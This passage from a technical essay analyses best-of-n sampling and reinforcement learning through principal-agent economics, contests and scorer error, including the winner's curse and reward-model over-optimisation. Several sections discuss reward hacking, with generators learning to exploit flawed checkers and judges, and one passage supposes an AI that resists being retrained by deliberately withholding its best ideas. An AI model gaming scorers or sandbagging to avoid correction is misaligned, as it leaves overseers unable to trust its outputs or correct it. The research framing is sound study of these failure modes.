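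If max@n has stalled and a group of sixteen attempts uses only one or two approaches, longer attempts may just repeat the same mistake. Assigning different approaches to the attempts, or raising k if it is below n, is the better first step. A judge can label the approach of each attempt in a sample of groups, so that the number of distinct approaches per group can be logged.

When the cause is unclear, a small grid of tests can separate the effect of longer attempts from the effect of more attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes sampling 64 attempts at each of 100 problems under each of five limits on interaction. For each combination of limit and number of attempts, it divides the gain from raising the limit by the sum of that gain and the gain from adding attempts. A ratio above 0.5 favours longer attempts and one below 0.5 favours more attempts,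 but this can guide how to allocate compute only if the two increases use about the same amount. The 32,000 attempts took about 30 to 60 minutes on one GPU for each model and problem category, far less than the 55 hours training took.

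## What principal-agent theory says about paying for the best

Economists have long studied principals who need one good result and rely on an agent to find it. These agents are firms, employees and contestants who respond to money, and the best way to pay them depends on what the principal can't see. The principal may see only the attempt the agent chooses to submit, or may see the result but not the work behind it. If several agents compete for one prize, each agent's effort also depends on its rivals.

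### When the agent chooses what to submit

In best-of-n, the principal's scorer ranks every attempt. When a consultant sketches sixteen designs and presents one, the consultant does the ranking, perhaps by how profitable each design would be to build. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, analyse this second situation with a model very close to one Armstrong and Vickers published in 2010. The agent makes n independent attempts, each worth x to the principal and y to the agent. It submits one, which the principal accepts or rejects. No money changes hands, and a rejection leaves both with nothing.

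If the principal accepts anything, the agent submits the attempt it values most. When the agent's values are unrelated to the principal's, this is no better for the principal than a random attempt. The principal can do better by announcing in advance a minimum value to the principal that an attempt must have to be accepted. The agent then submits its favourite among the attempts that qualify. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that more elaborate arrangements have no advantage, because a rule for accepting or rejecting a single submission can produce the same outcomes.

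Suppose an agent makes sixteen attempts, and x and y are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A principal that saw every attempt would get 0.94 on average. The table shows what it gets by setting a threshold:

| Threshold | Chance that an attempt qualifies | Average value if one does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 97% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
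| 0.9 | 81% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 56% | 0.975 | 0.55 |

A threshold of 0.8 gets the principal 93% of what it could get by choosing for itself. With only four attempts, the best threshold falls to 0.53, so to set it the principal needs to know roughly how many attempts the agent makes, but not y. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing how much the agent likes its proposal.

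#### The guaranteed share

For any distribution of values, some threshold gives the principal at least half of the expected best value, however badly the agent's preferences conflict with the principal's. The proof uses a prophet inequality, which compares a gambler with a prophet who knows a set of random values in advance. The gambler sees the values one at a time and must take each one or lose it. In 1984, Samuel-Cahn showed that a gambler who takes the first value above a well-chosen threshold expects at least half as much as the prophet.

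If the agent's attempts are ordered from its favourite to its least favourite, the agent submits the first one that clears the principal's threshold, which is also the one the gambler would take. The prophet corresponds to a principal that could see every attempt.

The proof is short when ties are impossible. Choose θ so that the best of the n values exceeds it exactly half the time. The best value can't be larger than θ plus the sum of all the amounts by which attempts exceed θ:

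E[best] ≤ θ + Σ E[max(0, xᵢ − θ)]

Some attempt qualifies half the time, and the principal then gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2. When only one attempt qualifies, the principal also gets its excess over θ. For each attempt, the probability that none of the others qualifies is at least one half, so these excesses contribute at least half of the sum. The principal's expected payoff is therefore at least half of the right-hand side.

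In general, no rule can guarantee the principal more than half the average value of the best attempt. In an example adapted from Kleinberg and Kleinberg's proof, nearly every attempt is worth 1 to the principal, one in 1,600 is worth 100, and the agent prefers the ordinary ones. Sixteen attempts include one worth 100 about 1% of the time, so the best of them is worth 1.99 on average. If the principal accepts ordinary attempts, it almost always gets 1. If it accepts only attempts worth 100, it gets one about 1% of the time and again averages about 1.

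When x and y are independent and ties are impossible, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the principal can also observe y, it can demand more from attempts that the agent especially likes. The guarantee is then 0.745 × (1 − 6/n), which exceeds 63% only when n is at least 40. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the constants 0.5, 0.63 and 0.745 are the largest possible under their respective assumptions.

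A threshold chosen to protect against every distribution may be a poor choice for a particular one. The threshold behind the 63% guarantee is the value that the best attempt exceeds 63% of the time. In the example with sixteen attempts, this threshold is 0.94 and yields only 0.61. Someone who has a sample of past scores should calculate the threshold from those scores.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider an agent that pays to find out which options on a known list are feasible. If an option is worth x when feasible, is feasible with probability p and costs c to check, the principal should apply its threshold to x − c/p. An option worth 10 that has an even chance of being feasible and costs 2 to check therefore counts as 6. This rule guarantees at least half of the best achievable value after checking costs. If the agent can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee they prove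 falls to about 32%.

### When the agent's effort is hidden

A principal that can judge the result may be unable to see how the agent reached it. This creates a problem economists call moral hazard, in which the agent bears the burden of its hidden choices but the principal shares the benefit. Paying the agent a share of the proceeds gives it some reason to work, but less than if it kept everything.

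#### Searching too narrowly

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies how this affects the breadth of a search. The agent is an entrepreneur who wants to solve a problem as soon as possible and divides a steady flow of effort among approaches. The agent alone pays the cost c of starting each new approach. An investor gives the agent a share α of the value of success but can't see which approaches the agent is trying.

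Wu treats the number of approaches, m, as continuous. When the difficulty of the problem is known, the chance of success by time t is

1 − exp(−ν·m·(1 − exp(−λt/m)))

where ν is the rate at which new approaches turn out to be sound and λ is the rate at which effort on a sound approach succeeds. Each approach has received t/m units of effort by then. Starting more approaches raises the number of sound ones but leaves less effort for each.

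An agent with share α behaves like a sole owner whose cost of starting an approach is c/α. It therefore spends longer on each approach and tries fewer of them. Wu proves that under the investor's preferred constant share, the agent has always tried fewer approaches than would be best for the two of them together. The table solves the model for the values in one of Wu's illustrations (λ = 1, ν = 0.85, c = 0.5 and a discount rate of 1), with a success worth 1:

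| Agent's share | Effort per approach | Approaches tried, relative to the ideal | Investor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.82 | 78% | 0.044 |
| 0.67 | 3.87 | 57% | 0.059 |
| 0.6 | 5.99 | 37% | 0.050 |

The investor does best by giving the agent about two thirds of the value, even though the agent then tries only 57% as many approaches as it should. A larger share would broaden the search, but the investor would give up more than it gained. If the share is below 0.59, the agent doesn't start.

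The optimal share can also change over time. If the difficulty is known, Wu finds that the share should fall, because an approach started early keeps raising the chance of success later. If the difficulty is unknown, a long run of failures discourages the agent, and the investor may have to raise the share for a while. These results cover only contracts under which the agent keeps adding approaches gradually, which excludes contracts with deadlines.

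#### Using a weaker model

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, apply similar reasoning to an agent that answers questions with a language model. The principal sees how accurate the answers are, but not which model the agent used or how many tokens it spent. The agent receives a share α of the value of the answers and pays for its own tokens. They describe each model's accuracy by

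q = M(1 − exp(−s·e))

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, s is how quickly it approaches that level, and e is the number of tokens spent beyond a fixed start-up amount. Extra tokens help less and less, so the agent stops when another token would cost more than its share of the improvement. If it uses the model at all, accuracy ends up at

M − c/(α·s)

where c is the price of a token. A smaller share therefore lowers accuracy even if the agent keeps the same model. It can also make the agent switch to a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson show that when the cheaper model becomes worth using at a smaller share than the stronger one, the agent switches at most once as its share rises.

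They fitted the curve to open models on mathematics problems. In one pair, the cheaper model was Llama-3.2-1B, which levels off at 50% accuracy, and the stronger was Llama-3.2-3B, which levels off at 82% and costs four times as much per token. The estimated switching point is a share of 0.367. Their fitted values imply the following results, with the principal's part measured in percentage points of accuracy:

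| Agent's share | Model used | Accuracy | Principal's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1B | 43% | 37 |
| 0.36 | 1B | 47% | 30 |
| 0.37 | 3B | 71% | 44 |
| 1 | 3B | 78% | 0 |

If only the 1B model existed, a share of 0.14 would be best for the principal. Raising the share to 0.36 adds four points of accuracy, but they are worth far less to the principal than the extra payment. At 0.37 the agent switches models, and the principal does better than at any smaller share. A principal that tried only small increases from 0.14 would conclude that paying more was a mistake.

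Sreenivas and Larson also had a simple learning algorithm choose the model and token budget by trial and error. It learned to switch at 0.409 instead of the predicted 0.367, and most other pairs came similarly close to their predictions. Because they set the stronger model's price for most pairs so that a switching point would exist, the results don't show how common such switches are in practice. In one pair the agent never switched, because the stronger model needed nearly a thousand tokens before it produced any correct answers. Even an owner who kept all the proceeds would have used the weaker model there.

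#### Actions the principal has not foreseen

A 2015 paper by Carroll showed that when a principal doesn't know everything an agent can do, a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, gives the principal the highest guaranteed payoff. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites the paper.

Suppose the principal knows of one action, which produces 100 and costs the agent 4. If the agent receives a 0.2 share of the output, it earns 20 − 4 = 16 from this action. If the agent prefers some other action, that action must earn the agent at least 16, so its output must average at least 80. The principal keeps four fifths of that, or at least 64, without knowing what the action is. No other share gives a higher minimum in this example.

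AISI objects that the result assumes no action can severely harm the principal, an assumption it doesn't want to make about AI agents. Suppose the agent finds a free action that produces 200 half the time and a loss of 1,000 the other half. If the agent gets 20% of gains and bears no losses, it expects 0.5 × 0.2 × 200 = 20, so it prefers this action to the known one, even though the principal expects to lose 420.

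Rewarding the best of k leaves a similar gap. The weakest attempts in a group all get the same centred advantage, so training discourages a failed attack equally whether it damages a live system or does nothing. If attempts can cause harm while they run, the trainer should penalize every attempt for the harm it causes, separately from the best-of-k reward.

### Several agents competing for one prize

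Another way to get a good result is to offer a prize for the best entry. *Crowdsearch* (2023) describes a 1995 model by Taylor in which agents decide whether to pay for random draws from a common distribution, and the agent with the highest draw wins. In a simplified version, each agent decides in advance how many draws to buy. Since every draw is equally likely to be the best, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of all the draws.

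If the prize is 64 and a draw costs 1, two firms buy 16 draws each in equilibrium, while eight firms buy 7 each. With more entrants, each firm is less likely to win and so buys fewer draws, but the total still rises from 32 to 56. Further entrants add little because the total cannot exceed 64, and they give the organiser more entries to evaluate.

Much of the early literature recommended small contests. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) note in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* that some models, including those of Fullerton and McAfee (1999) and Che and Gale (2003), put the ideal number of competitors at two. Two are enough to create competition, and each still has a good chance of winning.

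In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) argue that this advice overlooks the benefit of diverse solutions. They observe that a research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and an outstanding one than 101 good ideas, whereas a sales department wants all its salespeople to do well. They distinguish three kinds of project. Expertise-based projects depend on knowledge and careful work, and little on luck. In ideation projects, such as designing a logo, contestants can't predict the buyer's taste. In trial-and-error projects, contestants run experiments whose results they can't predict, then submit the best result.

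#### Less effort from each, but a better winner

An example of an ideation project shows when more entrants help. Suppose the prize is worth 2,000 and each contestant can raise its score by s points at a cost of s². Luck then adds or subtracts a random amount, drawn from the Gumbel distribution that Terwiesch and Xu use. With N identical contestants and a Gumbel scale of μ, each chooses

s = 1,000(N − 1)/(μN²)

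and the expected winning score is s + μ·ln N. The table compares μ = 10, where luck has a standard deviation of about 13 points, with μ = 20, where it is about 26:

| Contestants | Points from effort, less luck | Expected best, less luck | Points from effort, more luck | Expected best, more luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 31.9 | 12.5 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 32.6 | 9.4 | 37.1 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 31.7 | 5.5 | 47.1 |
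| 16 | 5.9 | 33.6 | 2.9 | 58.4 |

Each contestant works less as the contest grows, however much luck matters. Going from two contestants to sixteen more than doubles the winning score when luck matters more, but barely improves it when luck matters less, because the lost effort almost cancels the benefit of choosing from more entries.

Boudreau and colleagues looked for both effects in 9,661 programming contests on TopCoder, covering 645 problems. TopCoder often ran several contests on the same problem at once with different numbers of competitors, so the researchers could separate the effect of competition from the difficulty of the problem.

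Adding competitors lowered the whole distribution of scores, as the theory of incentives predicts. The highest score rose relative to the rest of the distribution, as one would expect from more independent attempts. The two effects were of similar size, so which was larger depended on the problem. Boudreau and colleagues measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of areas of knowledge it drew on. More competitors improved the best result on more uncertain problems, but on less uncertain ones the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of more attempts. Uncertainty also weakened the discouraging effect of extra rivals.

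Adding entrants doesn't always reduce effort. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022) finds that effort can rise or fall with the number of players when every entrant pays for its effort, win or lose. If entry is limited to selected players, they learn that their rivals are strong, which can encourage effort, but they also have fewer rivals to beat. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) shows that contestants respond to the gaps between consecutive prizes, not to the sizes of the prizes. In a contest that pays only the winner, the entire incentive comes from the gap between first and second place.

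#### Prizes and risk

A prize encourages risk because finishing last is no worse for a contestant than finishing second. The prize also doesn't depend on the margin of victory, so it can encourage the wrong risks. Suppose four of five contestants use a safe approach that scores 50. If the fifth does the same, it wins one time in five. If it instead takes a gamble that scores 51 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, it wins 30% of the time, but the expected best score rises only from 50 to 50.3.

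A different gamble scores 100 with probability 0.15 and 0 otherwise. It would raise the expected best score to 57.5, but the contestant would reject it because it wins only 15% of the time. The prize therefore leads the contestant to prefer the nearly worthless gamble to this more valuable one.

Whitmeyer (2021), in *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests*, considers charging contestants to submit an entry. A designer who cares about the best result should always charge a fee, while one who cares about the total of all results should choose either the highest possible fee or the lowest. Terwiesch and Xu propose an award that grows with the quality of the winning entry, which they find can lead to better solutions and higher profits for the organiser than a fixed award.

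### Paying for what each agent adds

The most direct way to align an agent's interests with the principal's is to give it its marginal reward, the amount by which it raises the best score. This applies the Clarke mechanism, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971 for public decisions. The mechanism bases each participant's payoff on the difference its presence makes to the total.

Let v be one agent's score, W the best score among the others, and C the agent's cost. If the scores and the costs use the same units, the agent's payoff is

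max(v, W) − W − C

The agent can't change W or the other agents' costs, so the effort, approach and risks that maximise its own payoff also maximise the expected best score minus everyone's costs, given what the others do. In the contest with five entrants, the valuable gamble would earn 7.5 on average, the nearly worthless one 0.3, and the safe approach nothing.

A fixed prize can make agents work too much. Suppose two agents can each pay 0.3 to try a problem, each independently succeeds half the time, and a solution is worth 1. If one agent tries, the expected gain is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20. If both try, it is 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15, so it is better for only one to try.

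Now suppose the principal offers a prize of 1, split equally if both succeed. An agent whose rival is trying expects to earn 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375, which exceeds its cost, so both try. But the second agent adds only 0.25 to the chance of a solution. The other 0.125 of its expected payment comes out of its rival's. If the principal instead paid each agent for what it adds, the second would expect only 0.25, which is less than its cost, and would not try.

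A smaller prize would also work here, since any prize between 0.6 and 0.8 attracts one agent but not both. But the principal has to know the agents' costs and chances of success to find this range. Paying for marginal contributions requires only the scores, provided they measure value on the same scale as the costs.

This method has two drawbacks that explain why organisers often prefer prizes. It can be expensive, because the winner receives its lead over the runner-up and the principal keeps only the runner-up's value. If only one agent tries the problem in the example, it receives the whole value of its solution and the principal gains nothing. The method also needs scores that measure how much better one solution is than another, whereas a prize needs only a ranking. A judge that only picks the better of two proposals can award a prize, but it can't calculate a marginal contribution.

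### What carries over to training

#### Reward costs nothing to give

An investor limits the agent's share because every payment reduces the investor's profit. A trainer pays for computing time but gives up nothing by setting a higher reward, so it can reward the generator with the whole value of its output minus the full cost of its effort. Wu notes that the agent would search as broadly as it should if it could buy the problem from the investor, but the agent would then have to pay money as well as receive it. A trainer can impose the equivalent of that payment because rewards can be negative.

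The generator can still underinvest if the designer gives the score too little weight. If the reward is half the score minus the full cost of tokens, the generator has the same incentive as an agent with a share of 0.5. With Sreenivas and Larson's figures for the two Llama models, a generator choosing between them would learn to use the stronger one at a weight of 0.5, but not at a weight below 0.367. A designer who reduces the score's weight to make room for another term, such as formatting, should reduce the weight on token cost in the same proportion.

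A generator can't opt out, but a length penalty can still train it to give up on hard prompts. If an attempt has a 1% chance of earning a reward of 1 and its length penalty is 0.02, trying yields −0.01 on average, while an empty output yields 0.

#### The attempts share one set of parameters

Entrants in a contest work less when they have more rivals because each has a smaller chance of being paid. This doesn't apply to the attempts in a training group, which come from one generator and aren't separate agents. A larger k can still make effort less worthwhile under marginal rewards, but that happens because the principal needs each attempt less. The finding that large contests weaken effort is therefore not a reason to use small groups in training.

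Attempts compete again if the trainer gives a fixed reward to the best-scoring one. Each update then favours outputs that beat the others in their group, even by a negligible margin, so the problems with risk and excess effort carry over. Suppose one generator makes both attempts in the example where trying costs 0.3 and succeeds half the time. Rewarding the winner with 1 trains it to try every time, for an expected gain of 0.15, while marginal rewards train it to try 80% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.16.

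Neither reaches the 0.20 that two separate agents could get if only one of them tried, because independent attempts can't be coordinated. To get the full gain, the trainer has to sample once or give the two attempts different instructions.

Sharing parameters also makes it important to give each attempt only its own marginal reward. In a contest that pays for marginal contributions, a firm that owned both leading entries would profit by withdrawing the weaker one, since this would widen the winner's lead. Something similar can happen in training if every attempt receives the sum of the group's marginal rewards. Two attempts that both score 0.9 have a total of 0, while attempts scoring 0.9 and 0 have a total of 0.9, so training would favour the second pair. The average marginal reward is also a poor measure of progress, because it falls to zero for a generator that always gives a perfect answer.

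#### The trainer usually sees every attempt

When the scorer ranks all the attempts, the principal doesn't need a threshold to protect itself from the agent's choice. Delegated search is relevant when a generator considers several ideas in its reasoning but writes out only one, or when an agent tries several solutions and chooses which to submit. The choice may favour short or familiar ideas. During training, the designer can address this by rewarding the quality of the submission. A threshold is more useful for a bought-in generator that the principal can't retrain, provided the principal has an estimate of how many ideas the generator considers.

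#### A generator need not aim at reward

The agents in these models know how the principal will pay them and work out the most profitable response. A generator may have no such aim and no notion of a reward, but training still makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

A larger reward can do less in training than in an economic contest. In the contest with paid draws, doubling the prize doubles the number of draws each firm buys. In training without a charge for effort, doubling every reward at most doubles the size of the update, and has no effect if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation. An economic agent can also switch to an approach it has never tried, but a generator must sample an approach before training can reinforce it, however valuable the approach is.

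The contests in *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) may be a closer comparison. Agents there decide only whether to enter and then do their best, so prizes affect who takes part but not how hard they work. Likewise, if the trainer fixes the length of every attempt, the reward can change which approaches the generator uses but not how many tokens each attempt contains.

The economic models would apply more literally to a generator that understood its training and had aims of its own. AISI points out that training can change an AI's preferences, which most economic models treat as fixed, and that an AI aware of this might want to avoid being changed. Such a generator might deliberately withhold its best ideas. Neither a threshold nor a marginal reward would reveal them, because both apply only to the attempts it produces.

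## When the scorer that picks the winner is wrong

The calculations so far have mostly treated an attempt's score as its value to the principal. But real scorers make mistakes, and the attempt with the highest of many scores tends to be one the scorer has overrated, which statisticians call the winner's curse. This affects every best-of-n system with an imperfect scorer. Training for the best of k can make it worse, because the generator can learn to produce outputs that are hard to score.

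### The winner's curse

Suppose an attempt's quality and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the highest of sixteen scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winner's score is error. The winner's true quality therefore averages about 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the scorer were perfect.

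Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average attempt that reflects quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Averaging four independent ratings of each attempt would halve the standard deviation of the error. The share of score variance that comes from real differences in quality would rise from 50% to 80%, and the winner's quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.58 standard deviations above the mean.

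The winner's curse inflates the estimate of the winner's quality, and scoring errors can also lead to a worse choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates the two problems and notes that the loss from a poor choice depends only on which option the experimenter selects, not on its estimated value. Halving every score in the example would make the estimate of the winner's quality accurate, but the same attempt would still win. A correction changes the choice only if it is larger for some attempts than for others.

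Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much picking the best-scoring candidate inflates its score. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of test items. The final version's score on those items exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In single choices among rewrites scored on 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's apparent lead over the average rewrite was real, depending on the model and task.

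### How training can favour errors

In the first example, the error has the same spread for every attempt, so the generator can't increase it. Now suppose the generator can produce two types of output. Type A always has a quality of 1 and a score of 1. Type B has a quality of 0, and its score is pure error with a standard deviation of 1. Type B might be a proposal so speculative that a judge can only guess at its merit.

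At k = 1, type A earns 1 on average and type B earns 0, so training favours A. The table gives the results for larger k. Its last two columns describe the mixture of types that maximises the expected top score.

| k in training | Top score, all A | Top score, all B | Share of B in the best mixture | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 14% | 0.94 |
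| 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 64% | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 93% | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 100% | 0.00 |

When k is 4 or more, a group of only worthless (type B) outputs has a higher expected top score than a group of only good (type A) outputs. Even at k = 2, including some type B outputs raises the expected top score. If one output is already type A, a second type A output adds nothing to the top score, while a type B output scores above 1 about 16% of the time and so adds 0.08 on average. At k = 4, training would raise the measured max@4 from 1.00 to 1.15 while nearly halving the true quality of the winner.

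*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) likewise notes that the best-of-n objective favours variable outputs. The objective rewards variation equally whether it comes from quality or from scoring error. Genuine variation in the quality of type A outputs gives some protection. If that quality had a standard deviation of 0.5, an all-B group would overtake an all-A group only when k was nearly 30.

Test suites that give only 0 or 1 create a similar problem because hard prompts get more weight. Suppose 2% of attempts on every prompt are wrong but pass the tests. Then one pass in 26 is false on a prompt that the generator solves half the time, compared with two in three on a prompt that it solves 1% of the time. At k = 8, the harder prompt gets about 140 times the weight of the easier one, so most of the reward goes to prompts where the tests are least reliable.

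Overrating an attempt does more damage than underrating one. If the scorer underrates a good attempt, another good attempt may win instead, but an attempt that is overrated enough will win. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training on flawed automatic checkers with training on an exact reward. One checker that erred towards accepting attempts lowered the true reward in every replication run, significantly in most of them, and a second optimistic checker did more harm.

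### More attempts with an imperfect reward model

When the scorer's errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every attempt, drawing more attempts always raises the winner's expected quality, though by less than it raises the winner's score. Rare, large errors can make extra attempts lower the expected quality instead. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is worthless but gets the highest possible score, which no other attempt reaches. A worthless attempt then wins 15% of the time with 16 attempts, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256.

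Gao and colleagues provided the classic measurements of this effect, known as over-optimisation. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. As they selected harder on a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the large model's score:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

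Here R is the gain over a single attempt, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of winners has moved from the generator's ordinary output. As n rises from 16 to 60,000, d grows only from 1.35 to 3.16. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 attempts, then tested it successfully at 60,000. They concluded that the reward models had other kinds of error too, since normal errors alone could not have produced the decline.

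Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the scorer. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried up to 8,192 attempts per prompt. The highest true gain rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only 40% over the range they tested, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make a large n safe. For the smallest reward model, the results were also consistent with growth with the logarithm itself. They found each peak using the true reward, which a designer would have to estimate independently.

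#### A remedy that limits the influence of high scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove an upper bound on what best-of-n loses compared with a better policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/n + ε√n

where C measures how rarely the generator produces what the better policy would, and ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary attempts. The first term falls as more attempts make a good one likelier to appear. The second rises because a large error on a rare output barely affects ε, but more attempts make that output likelier to appear and win. They also construct cases in which the loss really does grow with √n.

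Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, chooses among attempts at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. It maximises the expected score minus a charge for the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance that penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs. The solution multiplies each output's original probability by

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the charge and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the four attacks scoring 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with β = 0.2, λ comes out at 0.3. The best attack gets a probability of 75%, the second best 25%, and the others zero. At β = 0.1, the best attack always wins.

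Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single attempt:

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

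The remedy helped with the weakest reward model and had little effect with the stronger ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences across their tasks are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they tuned β but fixed n at 8,192.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question how much the remedy matters in practice. They observe that best-of-n with a well-tuned n mostly did better in those experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of attempts needed. They also measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen output beats an ordinary one, rather than by average quality. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor, and that the chi-squared method can be much worse.

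Best-of-n still gets worse in their analysis when n is too large. They instead draw N attempts and pick one at random from the top N/M, which is the top four when N = 64 and M = 16. The bound on the loss from scoring errors then depends on M and doesn't grow with N, although the designer has to choose M.

Average quality is a better measure than win rate for a red-teamer, because win rate counts a finding a hundred times as serious as the rest as a single win. A method can therefore have an excellent win rate and still miss that finding. In theory, the chi-squared method has an advantage when judged by average quality. The main experiments used problems with right or wrong answers, where Huang and colleagues expected little advantage, so the results don't show how much the method would help with graded findings. A designer can start by tuning n, and try Sriraman and Block's rule if n has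 to be large.

### When wrong answers pass the tests

Drawing attempts until one passes a test suite can raise accuracy only as far as the share of passing attempts that are correct. If 20% of attempts at a problem are correct and pass, and another 5% are wrong but pass, then a passing attempt is correct 80% of the time. Drawing more attempts makes it more likely that one passes, but doesn't raise the 80%.

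Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked them with much more extensive ones. Weaker models more often produced incorrect programs that passed the original tests. For several of these models, the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so the models could not have caught up however many attempts they made.

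If a false pass is harmful, the best number of attempts can be small even when extra attempts carry no penalty. Suppose a correct program scores 1, a false pass scores −1 and finding nothing scores 0. On the easy half of the problems, 50% of attempts are correct and 1% are false passes. On the hard half, 1% are correct and 5% are false passes. Stopping after four attempts gives the best average score, 0.38. Allowing sixteen lowers it to 0.27, and continuing until something passes lowers it to 0.15. Nearly all the easy problems are solved by the fourth attempt, so later passes come mostly from the hard ones, where they are usually false.

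Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern. When they penalized false passes, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The sensible limit therefore depends on how much a mistake harms the principal as well as on the test suite.

Training on such tests can increase the number of false passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks the share of responses that a checker accepts and the share that are correct. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, the accepted share rose during training while the correct share fell. When a tenth were wrong, both shares rose throughout the experiment. The paper also shows that different histories of correctness can produce the same record of acceptances, so a trainer can't detect the problem from the checker's results alone.

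A more accurate scorer helps but still makes errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two models as judges, using the majority vote of a separate panel as the reference. The weaker judge agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. With the stronger judge, training scores stayed close to panel scores, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that this judge newly credited during training.

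### Choosing with one scorer and rewarding with another

A different scorer from the one that picks the winner can set the training reward. Suppose one scorer picks the highest-scoring attempt, and a second scorer with independent errors rates it. Errors that raised the winner's first score don't, on average, raise its second. In the opening example, the winner's second score averages 1.25, its true quality. A type B winner averages 0 on the second score, however high its first score was, so the reward favours type A at every k.

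The rule for dividing the reward changes only slightly. An attempt's marginal reward is now the second score of the group's winner minus the second score of the attempt that would have won without it. Losing attempts still get 0, and the winner gets

second score of the winner − second score of the runner-up

Suppose the first judge gives the top two attacks 0.9 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.5. Using the second judge's scores lowers the winner's reward from +0.4 to −0.1. The trainer shouldn't round negative rewards up to zero, because that would reward scoring error again. The difference between two type B attempts averages 0, but rounding would raise that average to 0.56.

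This takes two extra evaluations per group. To average over all groups of k, the trainer can order the attempts by first score and put their second scores into the formulas for u and v. With G = 16 and k = 8, the top four attempts carry 96% of the weight in the estimated group value, so the trainer can closely approximate that estimate by giving only those four a second score and using the first score for the others.

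*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but can be worse than a less accurate one as a training reward. This can happen when its scores are so close together that training makes little progress.

The main drawback of a second scorer is noise, because its errors enter the reward directly. Splitting the existing evaluation items between two scorers can also make the choice worse. Hu and Tang tried choosing a rewrite on half of the test items and accepting it only if it also did better on the other half. With 16 items in total, this ended 1.6 points below simply keeping whichever rewrite scored best, a difference within the noise. They got a clearer benefit from 64 additional items that they never used for selection. Scoring the first and last instructions on these items took a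 tenth of the resources used for the original evaluations. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

#### Why the errors must be independent

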